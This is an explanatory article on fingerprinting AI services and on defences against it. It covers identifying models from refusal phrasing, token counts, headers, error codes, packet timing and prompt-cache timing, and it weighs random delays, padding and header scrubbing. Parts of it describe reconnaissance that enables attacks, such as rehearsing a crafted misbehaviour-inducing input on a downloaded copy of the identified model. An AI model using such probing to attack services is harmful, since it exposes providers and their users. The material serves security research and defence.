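# Randomising responses and infrastructure metadata as a defence against fingerprinting of AI services

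## Who tries to identify an AI service, and how

Fingerprinting an AI service means using what an outsider can observe to work out which model the service runs, which version of that model it is, or which software and hardware deliver it. Many providers don't disclose this. A company that sells a chatbot or a coding assistant often rents its language model from another company, or runs one whose developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the customer sees only a product name. Providers' reasons for withholding these details include easier upgrades, freedom to customise, and less exposure to attacks written for one particular model (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026, *AdaptPrint*).

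Withholding a model's name does little to hide which model a service uses if each model behaves in its own way. The service could also randomise the wording of its answers, the headers it sends, its delays or the sizes of its messages, so that an outsider cannot tell one model from another. How well that works depends on who is observing the service and what they can observe.

### What a request gives away

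A question to an AI service passes through several layers. The user types it into an application, such as a shop's help page. The application adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) and perhaps some documents it has looked up, then sends everything to a language model, usually through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces its answer one token at a time, picking each with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. The serving system, which is the software and hardware that run the model, often streams the tokens back in encrypted packets as they appear.

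The text of an answer carries a model's habits of wording. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found in *LLMmap* that models refuse harmful requests in distinctive phrases, and that these refusals stay consistent across system prompts. Metadata is everything a service sends apart from the answer's text, such as headers, identifiers, error codes and token counts. Timing includes the time to first token, which is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer, and the inter-token time, which is the interval between successive tokens of a streamed answer. Packet size is also observable, because encryption hides a packet's contents but not its length. When a service sends each token as it appears, a longer token can make a longer packet.

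Metadata can identify a model without any statistical analysis. In March 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reported that, within hours of the launch, a developer found the model's identifier by routing Cursor's traffic through a debugging proxy, a program that records what an application sends. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Cursor then confirmed the origin and said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to produce the final one.

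Token counts are a less obvious clue to a model's identity. Model families split text into tokens differently, so the same message has a different token count in each. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) audited 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many models and hosts. One endpoint, sold as Llama 4 Maverick, answered like Google's Gemma 4, and every bill showed Gemma 4's token counts.

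### Three observers

Three main kinds of observer can try to identify an AI service. A user can query it directly. An eavesdropper, such as an internet provider or whoever runs the office network, can record the encrypted traffic between user and service. When the service is an AI agent, a program in which a model operates a web browser for someone, each website it visits can monitor what it does there.

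| Observer | Answer text and refusals | Metadata | Timing | Packet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying user | Yes | Whatever the application passes on | Yes | Yes, on the user's own connection |
| Network eavesdropper | No | Only the unencrypted opening of the connection | Yes | Yes |
| Visited website | Only what the agent types into the page | Headers and connection details that the agent sends | Of the agent's requests, clicks and keystrokes | Of the agent's traffic to the site |

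The user who queries a service has the best view of it and can also choose the questions. This is active fingerprinting, while only watching or recording is passive fingerprinting. Parikh's active method first counts how often each of 94 models gives each one-word answer to prompts such as "Name a sound" or "Name a poet". It then puts such prompts to the unknown model and picks the model most likely to have produced the replies. With forty answers, it identified the exact model 92.5% of the time. This is a closed-set accuracy, which means the true model was known to be on the observer's list. The chance level, or the accuracy of blind guessing, is 1.1% for 94 equally likely models. Passive observers can also use text. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) uses stored answers to consumer questions that somebody else had asked for other purposes, and a single response was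 still enough to identify the system.

An eavesdropper can try to identify a model from encrypted traffic alone. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested this using only the time, size and direction of each packet. The researchers sent 60 prompts to ten models, a hundred times each, and summarised each recording as 168 statistics about sizes, gaps and bursts (runs of consecutive packets sent in the same direction). A classifier trained on labelled examples reached 97.7% balanced accuracy, which is the percentage of recordings it identified correctly for each model, averaged over the ten models. Guessing would score 10%. The models were small open ones running on the researchers' own server. A busy commercial service, with thousands of users sharing the hardware and a long network path, would probably blur the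 timing, so the figure is better taken as a measure of how much the traffic can reveal than of how well an internet provider would do today.

Published work on how visited websites identify AI agents has two targets that are easily confused: the agent software and the model it runs on. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, logged the opening handshake of each encrypted connection, the HTTP headers (lines of information that a browser attaches to its requests), the timing of requests, and mouse and keyboard events. A simple decision tree then separated six agents from one another, from people and from ordinary crawlers with 100% accuracy. Three of the six agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the tree distinguished those three by their agent software.

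In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the model itself. They ran 14 models through the same browser-control program, known as a harness, while a script on the page recorded clicks, scrolls, keypresses and the pauses between them. They scored a classifier trained on these records by F1, which combines the share of a model's sessions that the classifier finds with the share of its attributions that are right. F1 ranged from 45% for the hardest model to identify on a shopping task to 96% for the easiest on an encyclopaedia task, against about 7% for guessing. A classifier trained on one harness fell to near chance on another. Training on both raised the score to between 74% and 81%, so a website's operator needs examples of each combination of model and harness they expect to visit the site.

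These differences in view explain why a defence aimed at one observer may do nothing against another. Padding adds extra bytes to a message to hide its true size from an eavesdropper, but the querying user can still decrypt the message and read the answer. Rewording the answers changes what the user sees but may leave the timing of the tokens intact for the eavesdropper. Neither defence changes where an agent clicks. Lugoloobi and colleagues left headers, network addresses and connection handshakes out of their data, so an operator who scrubbed all three would not have lowered their scores. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which considers how companies look for unapproved AI agents on their computers, likewise finds that each vantage point covers only part of the path between an agent and its model.

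### What they want to learn, and why

Observers differ in how precise an answer they need. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) defines a family as a lineage of models with shared ancestry, a checkpoint as one particular set of trained weights, and an endpoint as one serving path to a checkpoint. The family is easier to identify than the exact model, though the gap narrows with more evidence. With ten one-word answers, Parikh identified the family 64% of the time and the exact model 55%; with 96 answers, he identified them 100% and 98% of the time. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) could detect differences even between closely related models, both distilled models (trained to imitate a larger one) and light adaptations of the same base. The signal weakened but did not vanish as they altered surface wording.

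The serving system is a less obvious target, since a model should compute almost the same thing on any brand of chip. Small differences arise because computers round numbers, the order of additions affects the rounding, and each combination of software and chip adds in its own order. When two tokens are almost equally likely, these differences can change which one is chosen. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, asked the same model on different systems whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup; the probability of "Yes" was 0.38 on one system and 0.56 on another. They used many such borderline questions to try to identify three components: the inference engine (the program that manages the requests), the attention backend (the code for one of the model's central calculations) and the type of graphics chip. At temperature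 zero, where the model always takes the most likely token, they succeeded every time. At temperature 0.9, average accuracy fell to 76%, 46% and 58%, against chance levels of 25%, 17% and 33%. The method requires the observer to know the model and its system prompt already and to build a working copy of every candidate system, so it cannot be used on the closed systems of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

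The motive security researchers stress most is attack. An attacker who learns that a service runs a certain open model can download a copy, use its internal workings to compute an input that makes it misbehave, and send that input to the real target. Pasquini and colleagues point out that if the model is closed, the attacker can rehearse on the developer's own API, where the application's operator will not notice the failed attempts. An attacker who knows the serving system can also exploit conventional software vulnerabilities, and Wimbauer and colleagues cite published ones in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used inference engines.

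Other observers are curious or are competitors. On 11 March 2026 a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter with no developer's name. Observers suspected it was DeepSeek's awaited V4 (The Standard, *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*) until the phone maker Xiaomi said it was an early test build of its own MiMo-V2-Pro (RTHK, 2026). Model developers have a legal interest. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed the method in *Reading Between the Lines* for an owner who suspects that a rival's service runs an unauthorised copy and who can send it only a limited number of questions. Website operators want to know which agents are visiting so they can set more specific rules for them, which is the stated purpose of *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of seven browsing agents. Customers want to check that they are getting the model they pay for, and any successful defence would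 make that harder too.

### LLMmap, the starting point of 2024

The obvious way to identify a model is to ask it, but the answers are unreliable. Pasquini and colleagues found that most models cannot give their own name, let alone their version, and that many give another model's name. Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model, gave its name as GPT-4, and SOLAR-10.7B gave GPT-3, probably because developers train such models on text generated by OpenAI's models. An operator can also put a false name in the system prompt.

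The tool LLMmap compares such replies as evidence, without assuming they are true. It looks for questions where the average distance between answers is large for two different models but small for two set-ups of the same model, such as a different system prompt or temperature. A step-by-step search selected eight questions that work well together from a pool of about 50. The pool included questions about the model itself, such as "Who created you?", harmful requests meant to provoke a refusal, ethical questions with a predictable answer, and sentences that mix languages.

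A ready-made embedding model then converts each of the eight questions and each answer into a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meaning. A further layer merges the two vectors of each question-answer pair and reduces them to 384 numbers. Finally, a small neural network combines the eight results and predicts which of 42 model versions gave the answers. To train it, the researchers simulated 75 applications for each model, varying the temperature, system prompt and way of feeding in documents. They tested it on applications whose system prompts and templates had not appeared in training. Average closed-set accuracy was 95.3% with all eight questions and about 90% with the first three, compared with 2.4% for guessing. Accuracy was lowest, at about 85%, for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which the network tended to confuse with a fine-tuned version of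 the same model.

### AdaptPrint and longer system prompts

Real services often give their models much longer instructions than LLMmap's experiments did. Li and colleagues collected ten system prompts written in the style of commercial services, which averaged more than eight times the length of the six they borrowed from LLMmap. With such long instructions, a model's answers to fixed questions drift from any reference answers collected in advance. Fixed questions also look suspicious because they are often unrelated to the assistant's subject. When Li and colleagues tested 144 LLMmap queries with an off-topic filter, it caught 133.

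The AdaptPrint method starts from the service's own answers. A helper model first writes an ordinary question on the service's subject, and the observer puts it to the service and every candidate model. The observer then cuts the service's answer partway through, has each candidate continue from the cut, and compares each continuation with what the service wrote. Next, the service and the candidates all answer a follow-up question, with the same conversation before them. The observer picks the candidate whose texts are closest overall to the service's, in meaning and in shared short sequences of words. In the continuation and follow-up steps, the long stretch of the service's own text is meant to make the right candidate write as the service did, whatever the hidden instructions were.

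In tests on 12 target models, each under 18 system prompts, AdaptPrint ranked the right model first among 27 candidates in 80.6% of cases (its top-1 accuracy), compared with 36.6% for LLMmap and 3.7% for guessing. Part of the gap between the two methods arose because LLMmap's reference fingerprints came from a single general system prompt. When Li and colleagues also gave LLMmap references from the other system prompts and cut the candidates to the 12 targets, LLMmap scored 57.4% and AdaptPrint 87.0%. AdaptPrint's 80.6% was achieved with three opening questions, and with only one it scored between 56% and 66%. Still, three questions require only six queries to the service, and the whole procedure cost about four cents per target. The 2024 LLMmap is no longer the state of the art, so defeating it does not show that a defence works against the best current methods.

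All these results are closed-set, meaning they assume that the model is on the observer's list, which may not be true in the field. Open-set accuracy measures how well the observer copes with models missing from the training data, ideally including the ability to answer "none of these". Pasquini and colleagues had LLMmap output a signature to look up in a database, to which anyone can add a new model without retraining. Accuracy was 91% for models used in training and 81% for models that were only in the database. A separate test for whether a model was altogether unknown was right a little over 82% of the time. AdaptPrint accepts its best candidate only if it leads the runner-up by a set margin, and a stricter margin rejects more unknown models but also misses more known ones. Good closed-set scores do not guarantee good open-set ones. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' browser experiments, Seed-2.0-Lite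 was the easiest model to pick from the list, but when they left it off, detection of it as unknown was worse than chance on three of four tasks.

### Suppressing, standardising and randomising

Services already interfere with fingerprinting unintentionally. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) lists random sampling, refusal policies, filters, differing system prompts and gradual changes in the model among the things that disrupt behavioural identification. A service can also deliberately hide a feature in three ways. Suppose its error messages carry a code, E-417, that only one inference engine uses. The service can suppress the code by leaving it out, standardise the message by sending the same plain "error" that every other service sends, or randomise the code by drawing a new one for each message from a list that covers all the common engines.

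Suppression is the simplest defence for error codes, and it leaves nothing to analyse. Every answer has to contain words and take time to arrive, so a service can only standardise or randomise its text and timing. Standardising works only if enough services agree on a common form, and a common speed would have to be one that the slowest service can sustain. Randomising requires no agreement, but an observer who can ask the same question a hundred times can average out much of the variation.

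## How much noise it takes to hide a difference

Random variation hides the difference between two services only until an observer has collected enough measurements. The number needed depends on the sizes of the difference and the noise.

### The sample-size formula

Suppose an observer knows that a service runs either model A or model B and can measure one feature of it, such as the inter-token time. The feature is on average Δ (delta) higher for B than for A. Single measurements scatter around each average with a standard deviation of σ (sigma). If the scatter follows a normal distribution, about two-thirds of measurements fall within one σ of the average.

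When σ is larger than Δ, one measurement says little, so the observer averages n of them. Averaging n independent measurements shrinks the spread to σ/√n. The observer then draws a line halfway between the two expected averages and answers "B" if the measured average lies above it. The line is Δ/2 away from each expected average. A normally distributed quantity lands more than 1.96 standard deviations above its mean 2.5% of the time, and equally often that far below. The observer therefore errs 2.5% of the time each way when Δ/2 = 1.96 × σ/√n. Solving for n gives:

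n = (2 × 1.96 × σ/Δ)²

If the average inter-token times are 30 and 33 milliseconds (ms) and σ is 5 ms, the observer needs (3.92 × 5/3)², or about 43 tokens, which is a sentence or two. If the service then lengthens every gap by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 20 ms, σ rises to √(5² + 20²) = 20.6 ms, because the squares of independent standard deviations add. The observer now needs about 730 tokens, or roughly 550 words of English, which one long answer supplies.

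This noise makes users wait longer, because a delay cannot be negative. A uniform delay, which is equally likely to take any value in a range, must run from 0 to 69 ms to have a standard deviation of 20 ms. It adds about 35 ms per token on average, more than the model itself takes.

| Standard deviation of the added delay | Average delay per token | Added to a 500-token answer | Tokens the observer needs |
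|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 ms | 0 s | 43 |
| 10 ms | 17 ms | 9 s | 214 |
| 20 ms | 35 ms | 17 s | 726 |
| 40 ms | 69 ms | 35 s | 2,775 |

Random delays favour the defender because users' waiting time grows in proportion to the noise, while the number of measurements an observer needs grows with its square. But tokens are plentiful, so an observer can collect many measurements. *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) describes the same square law for attacks that recover a secret key from the time a computer takes to use it. If such an attack works with 1,000 measurements that have a standard deviation of 10 ms, adding a random delay with a standard deviation of one second raises the number needed to about 10 million, but the delay would have to average several seconds. Kocher thought 10 million measurements were more than most attackers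 could gather, though still too small a margin for cryptography.

In the formula, halving Δ has the same effect as doubling σ, and it can add far less delay. If A's operator slowed every token by a constant 3 ms, the two averages would match, and 500 tokens would take 1.5 seconds longer. But this is standardising rather than randomising, and it requires A's operator to know B's speed. Any difference in the spread or pattern of the gaps would also remain.

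A difference of 3 ms is hard for the observer to detect. In the traffic that Pouryousef and colleagues recorded from ten models, the median gap between response packets ranged from about 19 to 52 ms. For two models at opposite ends of that range, with the same σ of 5 ms, the 20 ms noise would hide the difference for about six tokens.

### When measurements depend on one another

The formula assumes that measurements are independent, but timing measurements often aren't. In *SILENT*, Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues (2025) point out that one measurement can affect the next by changing a processor's caches or clock speed. An observer who ignores this underestimates the noise and sees differences that don't exist. For instance, an earlier tool reported a timing leak in the encryption library mbedTLS that researchers could not confirm by reading the code. When Dunsche and colleagues re-examined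 the data, they found strong correlation between measurements, which had probably caused a false positive.

In a streamed answer, a busy server is likely to slow several tokens in a row. If neighbouring gaps between tokens have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, the observer needs three times as many tokens, about 130 instead of 43. If the load slows or speeds up a whole answer, more tokens from the same answer don't help, and the observer has to measure at different times of day.

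Correlation can also work against the defender. The figure of 730 applies when each delay pushes back every later token. If the model instead generates tokens at its normal pace and the server holds each one for up to 69 ms, the delays do not accumulate, which users would prefer. But holding a token longer lengthens the gap before it and shortens the gap after it, so the delays almost cancel, and the duration of the whole answer changes by at most 69 ms. An observer who divides that duration by the number of tokens would need at most about 64 tokens.

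Dunsche and colleagues' method uses a small pilot sample to estimate how many measurements an observer would need to detect a difference of a given size. It also lets the tester set a threshold below which a difference doesn't count, because a large enough sample will expose even a trivial one. Anyone testing a defence faces the same problem, since two real services will nearly always differ in something. It is therefore more useful to measure how many observations it takes to tell the services apart, and whether an observer could collect that many.

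### The best any observer could do

An observer can do more with measurements than average them, so a defender would like a limit that holds for every method. Total variation distance gives such a limit for telling apart two services, A and B. It is half the sum, over all possible measurements, of the absolute difference between a measurement's probability under A and under B. It ranges from 0, when the two services behave identically, to 1, when no measurement could come from both. It equals the best possible observer's advantage, which is the rate of correct "yes" answers to "Is this A?" minus the rate of false ones. An observer who errs 2.5% of the time on each service has an advantage of 0.95.

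A single undisturbed gap in the example gives an advantage of 0.24, and the uniform delay lowers this to 0.04. The advantage doesn't reach zero because the delay adds the same average amount to both services, so the distributions widen but their means stay 3 ms apart.

The shape of the noise matters as well as its size. Exponential delays, which are mostly short and occasionally long, add an average wait of only 20 ms for a standard deviation of 20 ms, but they can hide a time difference less well than normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows why. It studies whether one customer can tell that a text is already in a service's prompt cache (stored computation that makes a repeated prompt start faster), rather than whether a customer can identify the model. The observer compares two groups of requests, one of which a cached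 text would speed up. The shortest of several exponential delays is usually close to zero, so the observer compares only the fastest response in each group. With eight requests per group, the paper's bounds imply that keeping the observer's advantage to 0.1 requires normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of about 8 times the time difference, or exponential delays averaging about 38 times it.

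Uniform delays are also vulnerable because they stop abruptly at 0 and 69 ms, which makes the shortest and longest gaps unusually informative. An observer who knows the range and compares how likely each gap is under A and under B would need roughly 330 tokens instead of 730.

Mutual information measures the same leakage in bits, as the average amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty about which model is running. It also works for more than two services. Identifying one of two equally likely models takes 1 bit, and identifying one of ten takes 3.32 bits. In the example, one undisturbed gap supplies about 0.06 bits, and one delayed gap supplies less than 0.01. Independent gaps can supply at most the sum of their separate amounts, so with noise the observer can still get the same information but has to wait for more gaps.

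Fano's inequality turns missing information into unavoidable mistakes. For K possible models and an error rate P, it states:

uncertainty left ≤ h(P) + P × log₂(K − 1)

Here h(P) is the average number of bits needed to say whether the guess was wrong. The last term covers the bits needed, when it was wrong, to identify the correct one among the other K − 1 models. If the observations supply 1 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify one of ten models, the inequality limits accuracy to about 58%. In the two-model example, 97.5% accuracy requires at least 0.83 bits, and therefore at least 14 undisturbed tokens or about 100 delayed ones.

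The limit is useful to a defender because it also covers classifiers nobody has built yet. However, it is usually loose, and the information has to be estimated from limited data. Pouryousef and colleagues applied it to model identity and estimated that one group of packet features leaked 3.02 of the 3.32 bits, so the limit guarantees little protection in that case.

### Fresh noise and fixed noise

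So far the service has drawn a new delay for every token. Fresh noise like this is vulnerable to what privacy researchers call an averaging attack. *Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) describes the attack for surveys in which each participant adds noise to an answer before reporting it. Someone who sees many noisy reports of the same answer can average them and recover the true answer. The usual remedy is to draw the noise once, store the result and reuse it.

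An AI service could likewise draw one delay per session, between 0 and 69 ms, and add it to every gap in that session. The observer can then measure the session's pace precisely and still not know which model produced it. A pace of 70 ms per token could be model A with a delay of 40 ms or model B with a delay of 37 ms. The observer's advantage stays at about 0.04 however long the session lasts.

The observer can get around this by opening more sessions, since each one draws a new delay. Averaging their speeds would take almost 700 sessions. But a session that runs faster than 33 ms per token cannot be B, and one slower than 99 ms cannot be A. About 4% of sessions are decisive, so around 70 sessions in total are enough for an error of 2.5% each way. If the provider fixed the delay per account, the observer would need 70 accounts, which takes more effort but is still practical where accounts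 are free. Sun and Xiao likewise assume an attacker with several accounts that the provider cannot link, and they treat the accounts as a one-off cost because the attacker can reuse them.

Fixed noise has another weakness when the thing it hides changes. *RAPPOR* (2014), which describes a system for collecting statistics from users' software, warns that stored noise fully protects a value over time only if the value stays the same or changes in an uncorrelated way. If a service replaces model A with model B while an account's delay stays fixed, the account's pace shifts by exactly 3 ms. The customer can see that something changed and on what day, and can compare the date with public model releases. A fixed value can also be used to track the account that carries it, so *RAPPOR* adds fresh noise on top of the stored noise.

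Whether fixed noise works therefore depends on who controls when it is redrawn. The web browser Brave slightly alters some of the features that websites use to recognise a visitor. Brave's *Fingerprinting defenses 2.0* explains that a site gets the same altered values throughout a session, while other sites get different ones. The person browsing decides when to start a new session, so the site cannot do so at will, but a user who queries an AI service can. Fixed noise should thus protect an AI agent from fingerprinting by the websites it visits better than it protects a chatbot from fingerprinting by its own users, at least if the site cannot pool visits from many copies of the same agent.

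### Testing against a retrained observer

A defence can look better than it is if the observer doesn't adjust to it. The observer described earlier drew a line at 31.5 ms, halfway between 30 and 33. If the service adds an average of 35 ms to every gap, both models come out far above that line, so the observer answers "B" every time and accuracy drops to 50%. A constant delay of 35 ms would have the same effect. The observer can correct for the added delay by measuring the defended services and moving the line to about 66 ms.

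A retrained observer collects data from the defended service and trains the classifier again on it. In *Adaptive Traffic Camouflage*, Worae, Mastorakis and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference retraining makes when identifying internet-connected devices, rather than AI models, from encrypted traffic. Every ten seconds, their defence chose whether to pad, split or delay packets, or leave them unchanged. The scores are F1 averaged over six device types and five classifiers.

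| Dataset | No defence | Defended, classifier trained on undefended traffic | Defended, retrained observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IoT-2022 | 0.917 | 0.796 | 0.925 |
| IoT Sentinel | 0.895 | 0.687 | 0.791 |
| UNSW | 0.854 | 0.732 | 0.832 |

On two of the three datasets, retraining the classifiers undid most or all of the defence's effect. New random draws of the same defence didn't restore it. The retrained classifiers scored within 0.002 of their earlier results, because they had learned the distribution that the defence produces and new draws come from that same distribution. Tests without retraining can also rank defences wrongly. On CIC-IoT-2022, a defence that picked its changes at random was the weakest of four against the old classifiers, which scored 0.880, but marginally the strongest against the retrained ones, which scored 0.916.

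Testing a defence against a retrained classifier isn't sufficient either if the classifier is weak. *Deep Fingerprinting* (2018) tested classifiers that identify which of 95 websites someone is visiting over Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. After training on traffic defended by padding called WTF-PAD, an older classifier reached 16.0% accuracy and a new neural network reached 90.7%. Two defences that standardised the traffic by sending packets at a constant rate kept all six classifiers below 17%, but increased the amount of data sent by 246% and 328%.

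### One channel left open

The calculations above each concern a single feature, but an observer can combine several. Together, they carry at least as much information about the model as the leakiest feature alone. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed all the timing statistics from their classifier's input and retrained it, it identified the model 95.67% of the time, the same as before, because bursts and packet sizes already contained the information that timing had contributed. Hiding those timing statistics, even perfectly, would therefore not have been enough by itself to make the model harder to identify on that traffic.

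Random padding has a similar limit. *Whisper Leak* (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper can detect the topic of a prompt, not the model, from encrypted traffic. It measured how well a classifier ranked conversations on the chosen topic above all others, with 100% as a perfect ranking. On newly collected traffic from Microsoft-hosted GPT-4o-mini, padding of random length lowered the score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. The paper says this is probably because padding doesn't change the timing, and because the random lengths average out as the sizes add up.

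The clearest example for model identity is *Invisible Traces* (Bhardwaj and Mishra, 2025), which combines active and passive fingerprinting. It simulated 1,000 applications built on 14 models, so guessing would score about 7%. The active observer used LLMmap and identified 71.8% of the applications after one answer and 74.4% after ten. The passive observer ran a text classifier on answers to ordinary requests, such as a learner asking a language tutor for tips, and improved from 70.8% to 79.4%. LLMmap's early plateau illustrates that the square-root law covers only random errors. If a system prompt makes one model answer like another, asking more questions of the same kind repeats the mistake.

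Bhardwaj and Mishra then took a weighted average of the probabilities that the two methods gave to each model. Accuracy rose to 80.5% with one answer of each kind and 86.5% with ten, because the methods failed on different applications. For Qwen2.5-72B, LLMmap alone was right 70% of the time, the text classifier 87%, and the two together 92%. Asking the application which model it ran, the crudest active method, was 31.6% accurate and did not improve the combination.

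They did not test a defence, but their figures suggest that a partial one, an off-topic filter that blocked every LLMmap question while the service changed nothing else, would have lowered this observer's accuracy from 86.5% to 79.4%.

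## Removing or varying headers and other service metadata

An AI service can easily leave out most of its headers. It is harder to find every field that identifies the service and decide which of those fields customers need.

### What a reply can disclose

Server software often puts its own name into its replies. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for 15 programs that run or manage language models. It searched for default port numbers, page titles, known API paths and banners such as "Ollama is running", from a popular program for running open models. These signs identify the serving system rather than the model. By 20 April 2025 the study had found 320,102 publicly reachable services, including 155,423 that ran Ollama and 6,077 that ran vLLM.

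Commercial APIs send more metadata, and their providers document much of it. OpenAI's *API Overview* lists headers for the customer's organisation, the API version, the processing time in milliseconds, a request identifier and up to nine figures about rate limits, which cap how much a customer may use in a given period. AWS's *Rate limits* lists similar figures for Anthropic's models, in headers whose names begin with "anthropic-ratelimit". Varying those figures would not hide the provider, because the header names include "anthropic".

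Request identifiers and error codes can also help identify a service. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, customers who use Claude through Anthropic's service on Amazon's cloud receive both an Amazon request identifier and an Anthropic one, which together reveal the host and the developer. When overloaded, Anthropic's API returns the code 529, which is not part of the HTTP standard.

Error messages can even separate versions of one model. Anthropic has two settings, extended and adaptive thinking, that control how a model reasons before it answers. Claude 4.5 and earlier models reject the adaptive setting, while Claude 4.7 and later models reject the extended one, so two requests show roughly how old a hidden Claude model is. Another setting, "between_tools", works only on Claude Sonnet 5.5, so a single accepted request identifies that model. Rewording the model's answers would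 not prevent this, since a rejection contains none of the model's writing. The test works only on services that forward these settings to Anthropic and pass back the result. A gateway, which gives customers access to many providers' models through one interface, might do so, but a shop's chat window would not.

Some APIs also return fields that describe the model more directly, such as the system fingerprint, a code that typically changes when the provider replaces the underlying model. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) recorded this code and the number of tokens that came from the prompt cache throughout a 25-turn conversation. They treated a new code or a sudden fall in cached tokens as a sign that the service had switched models partway through. Ordinary token counts can also help identify the model.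 For example, the bills for the endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick showed Gemma 4's token counts.

### Processing times in headers

Some headers report how long the server took, so they can also undo a defence that disguises response times. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, found many such timings while studying 17 API providers in September and October 2024. The study tested which providers cached prompts and whether one customer's prompt could speed up the response to another's.

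In their main test, Gu and colleagues sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, between one and 25 times. They then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters from a second account and measured the time to first token. If the provider shares its cache between customers, the response to this second prompt should tend to start sooner than the response to a completely new one. They collected 250 timings of each kind, and counted a difference only if chance would produce one that large in fewer than one in 100 million tests. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers. At those seven, an outsider could in principle have checked whether somebody had recently sent a particular text. At least five providers made changes after learning of the results.

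The audit measured the state of a cache, not a model's identity, but it also revealed part of the design of one closed model. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which turns text into vectors, responded faster when a prompt shared only its opening with an earlier one. A service can reuse the stored computation for an opening only if the calculation for each token doesn't depend on later tokens. Not all embedding models work this way, and OpenAI had not disclosed whether this one did. The vectors also differed very slightly between cached and uncached replies, and Gu and colleagues suspected that some further variation came from different types of graphics chip.

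More than half of the APIs returned the server's own measurement of how long a request took, often in an undocumented header. Where both the server's and the client's measurements were available, Gu and colleagues compared how well each separated cached prompts from new ones. They scored each by average precision, which is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for guessing in this test.

| API | Timed by the observer | Timed by the server |
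|---|---|---|
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 0.86 |

On these undefended services, the processing time reported by the server was at best moderately better than the observer's own measurement. It is far more useful when a defender adds noise to the network path, because the server stops its clock before the noise is added. Suppose the average processing times of two models differ by 20 ms, the server's own scatter has a standard deviation of 10 ms, and a proxy in front of the server adds random delays with a standard deviation of 100 ms. By the sample-size formula, an observer who times the replies needs about 390 requests, while one who reads the header needs only four. Users would then wait longer for replies with little added protection, unless the operator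 removes the header or adds the delay before the clock stops.

Fields other than timing headers also need this check. When Gu and colleagues tested DeepSeek, they could find no difference in speed between cached and new prompts, but each reply contained the number of cached tokens, so a user could still tell whether a prompt had been cached.

### How a gateway hid operating systems

Network engineers faced a similar problem more than twenty years ago. Nmap, a free scanning tool, identifies a machine's operating system by sending it unusual packets and comparing the replies with a database. *A practical approach for defeating Nmap OS-Fingerprinting* explains that this works because each operating system implements TCP/IP, the basic protocols of the internet, in its own way, so each reacts differently to such packets.

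*Defeating TCP/IP Stack Fingerprinting* (Smart, Malan and Jahanian, 2000) describes a "scrubber", a gateway between a network of mixed machines and the internet that hides identifying clues in the traffic. It suppresses some clues by dropping probes that do not begin with TCP's normal opening handshake. It standardises others by putting the optional settings in each TCP header into a fixed order and cutting every error message to the same amount of quoted data. It also randomises the sequence numbers TCP uses to track the bytes sent. For each new connection, it chooses a random number, adds it to every outgoing sequence number and subtracts it from returning acknowledgements, so that both ends still agree.

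Without the scrubber, Nmap correctly identified a test machine's operating system as FreeBSD. With it, Nmap guessed 14 operating systems from three vendors, all wrong. The scrubber passed data at 86.9 megabits per second, compared with 87.1 for plain forwarding. Smart and colleagues credited the result mainly to the handshake rule and the fixed order of options. Most of the protection therefore came from suppressing and standardising, at least against the Nmap of that time.

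Randomising can completely hide what a starting sequence number reveals about the operating system. Sequence numbers return to zero after about 4.3 billion, so adding a number drawn uniformly at random from the whole range makes every starting value equally likely, whatever the machine originally chose. An observer learns nothing about the operating system from these values, however many they collect. Random delays don't give the same protection because they leave the difference between the average timings in place.

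An AI service can replace each request identifier with a fresh random string, because customers need the identifier to be unique but have no use for its meaning. The prefix, length and character set must also be ones that many services use, or the format could still help identify the service. OpenAI treats changes to the length or format of its identifiers as backwards-compatible, so a well-written client should handle them.

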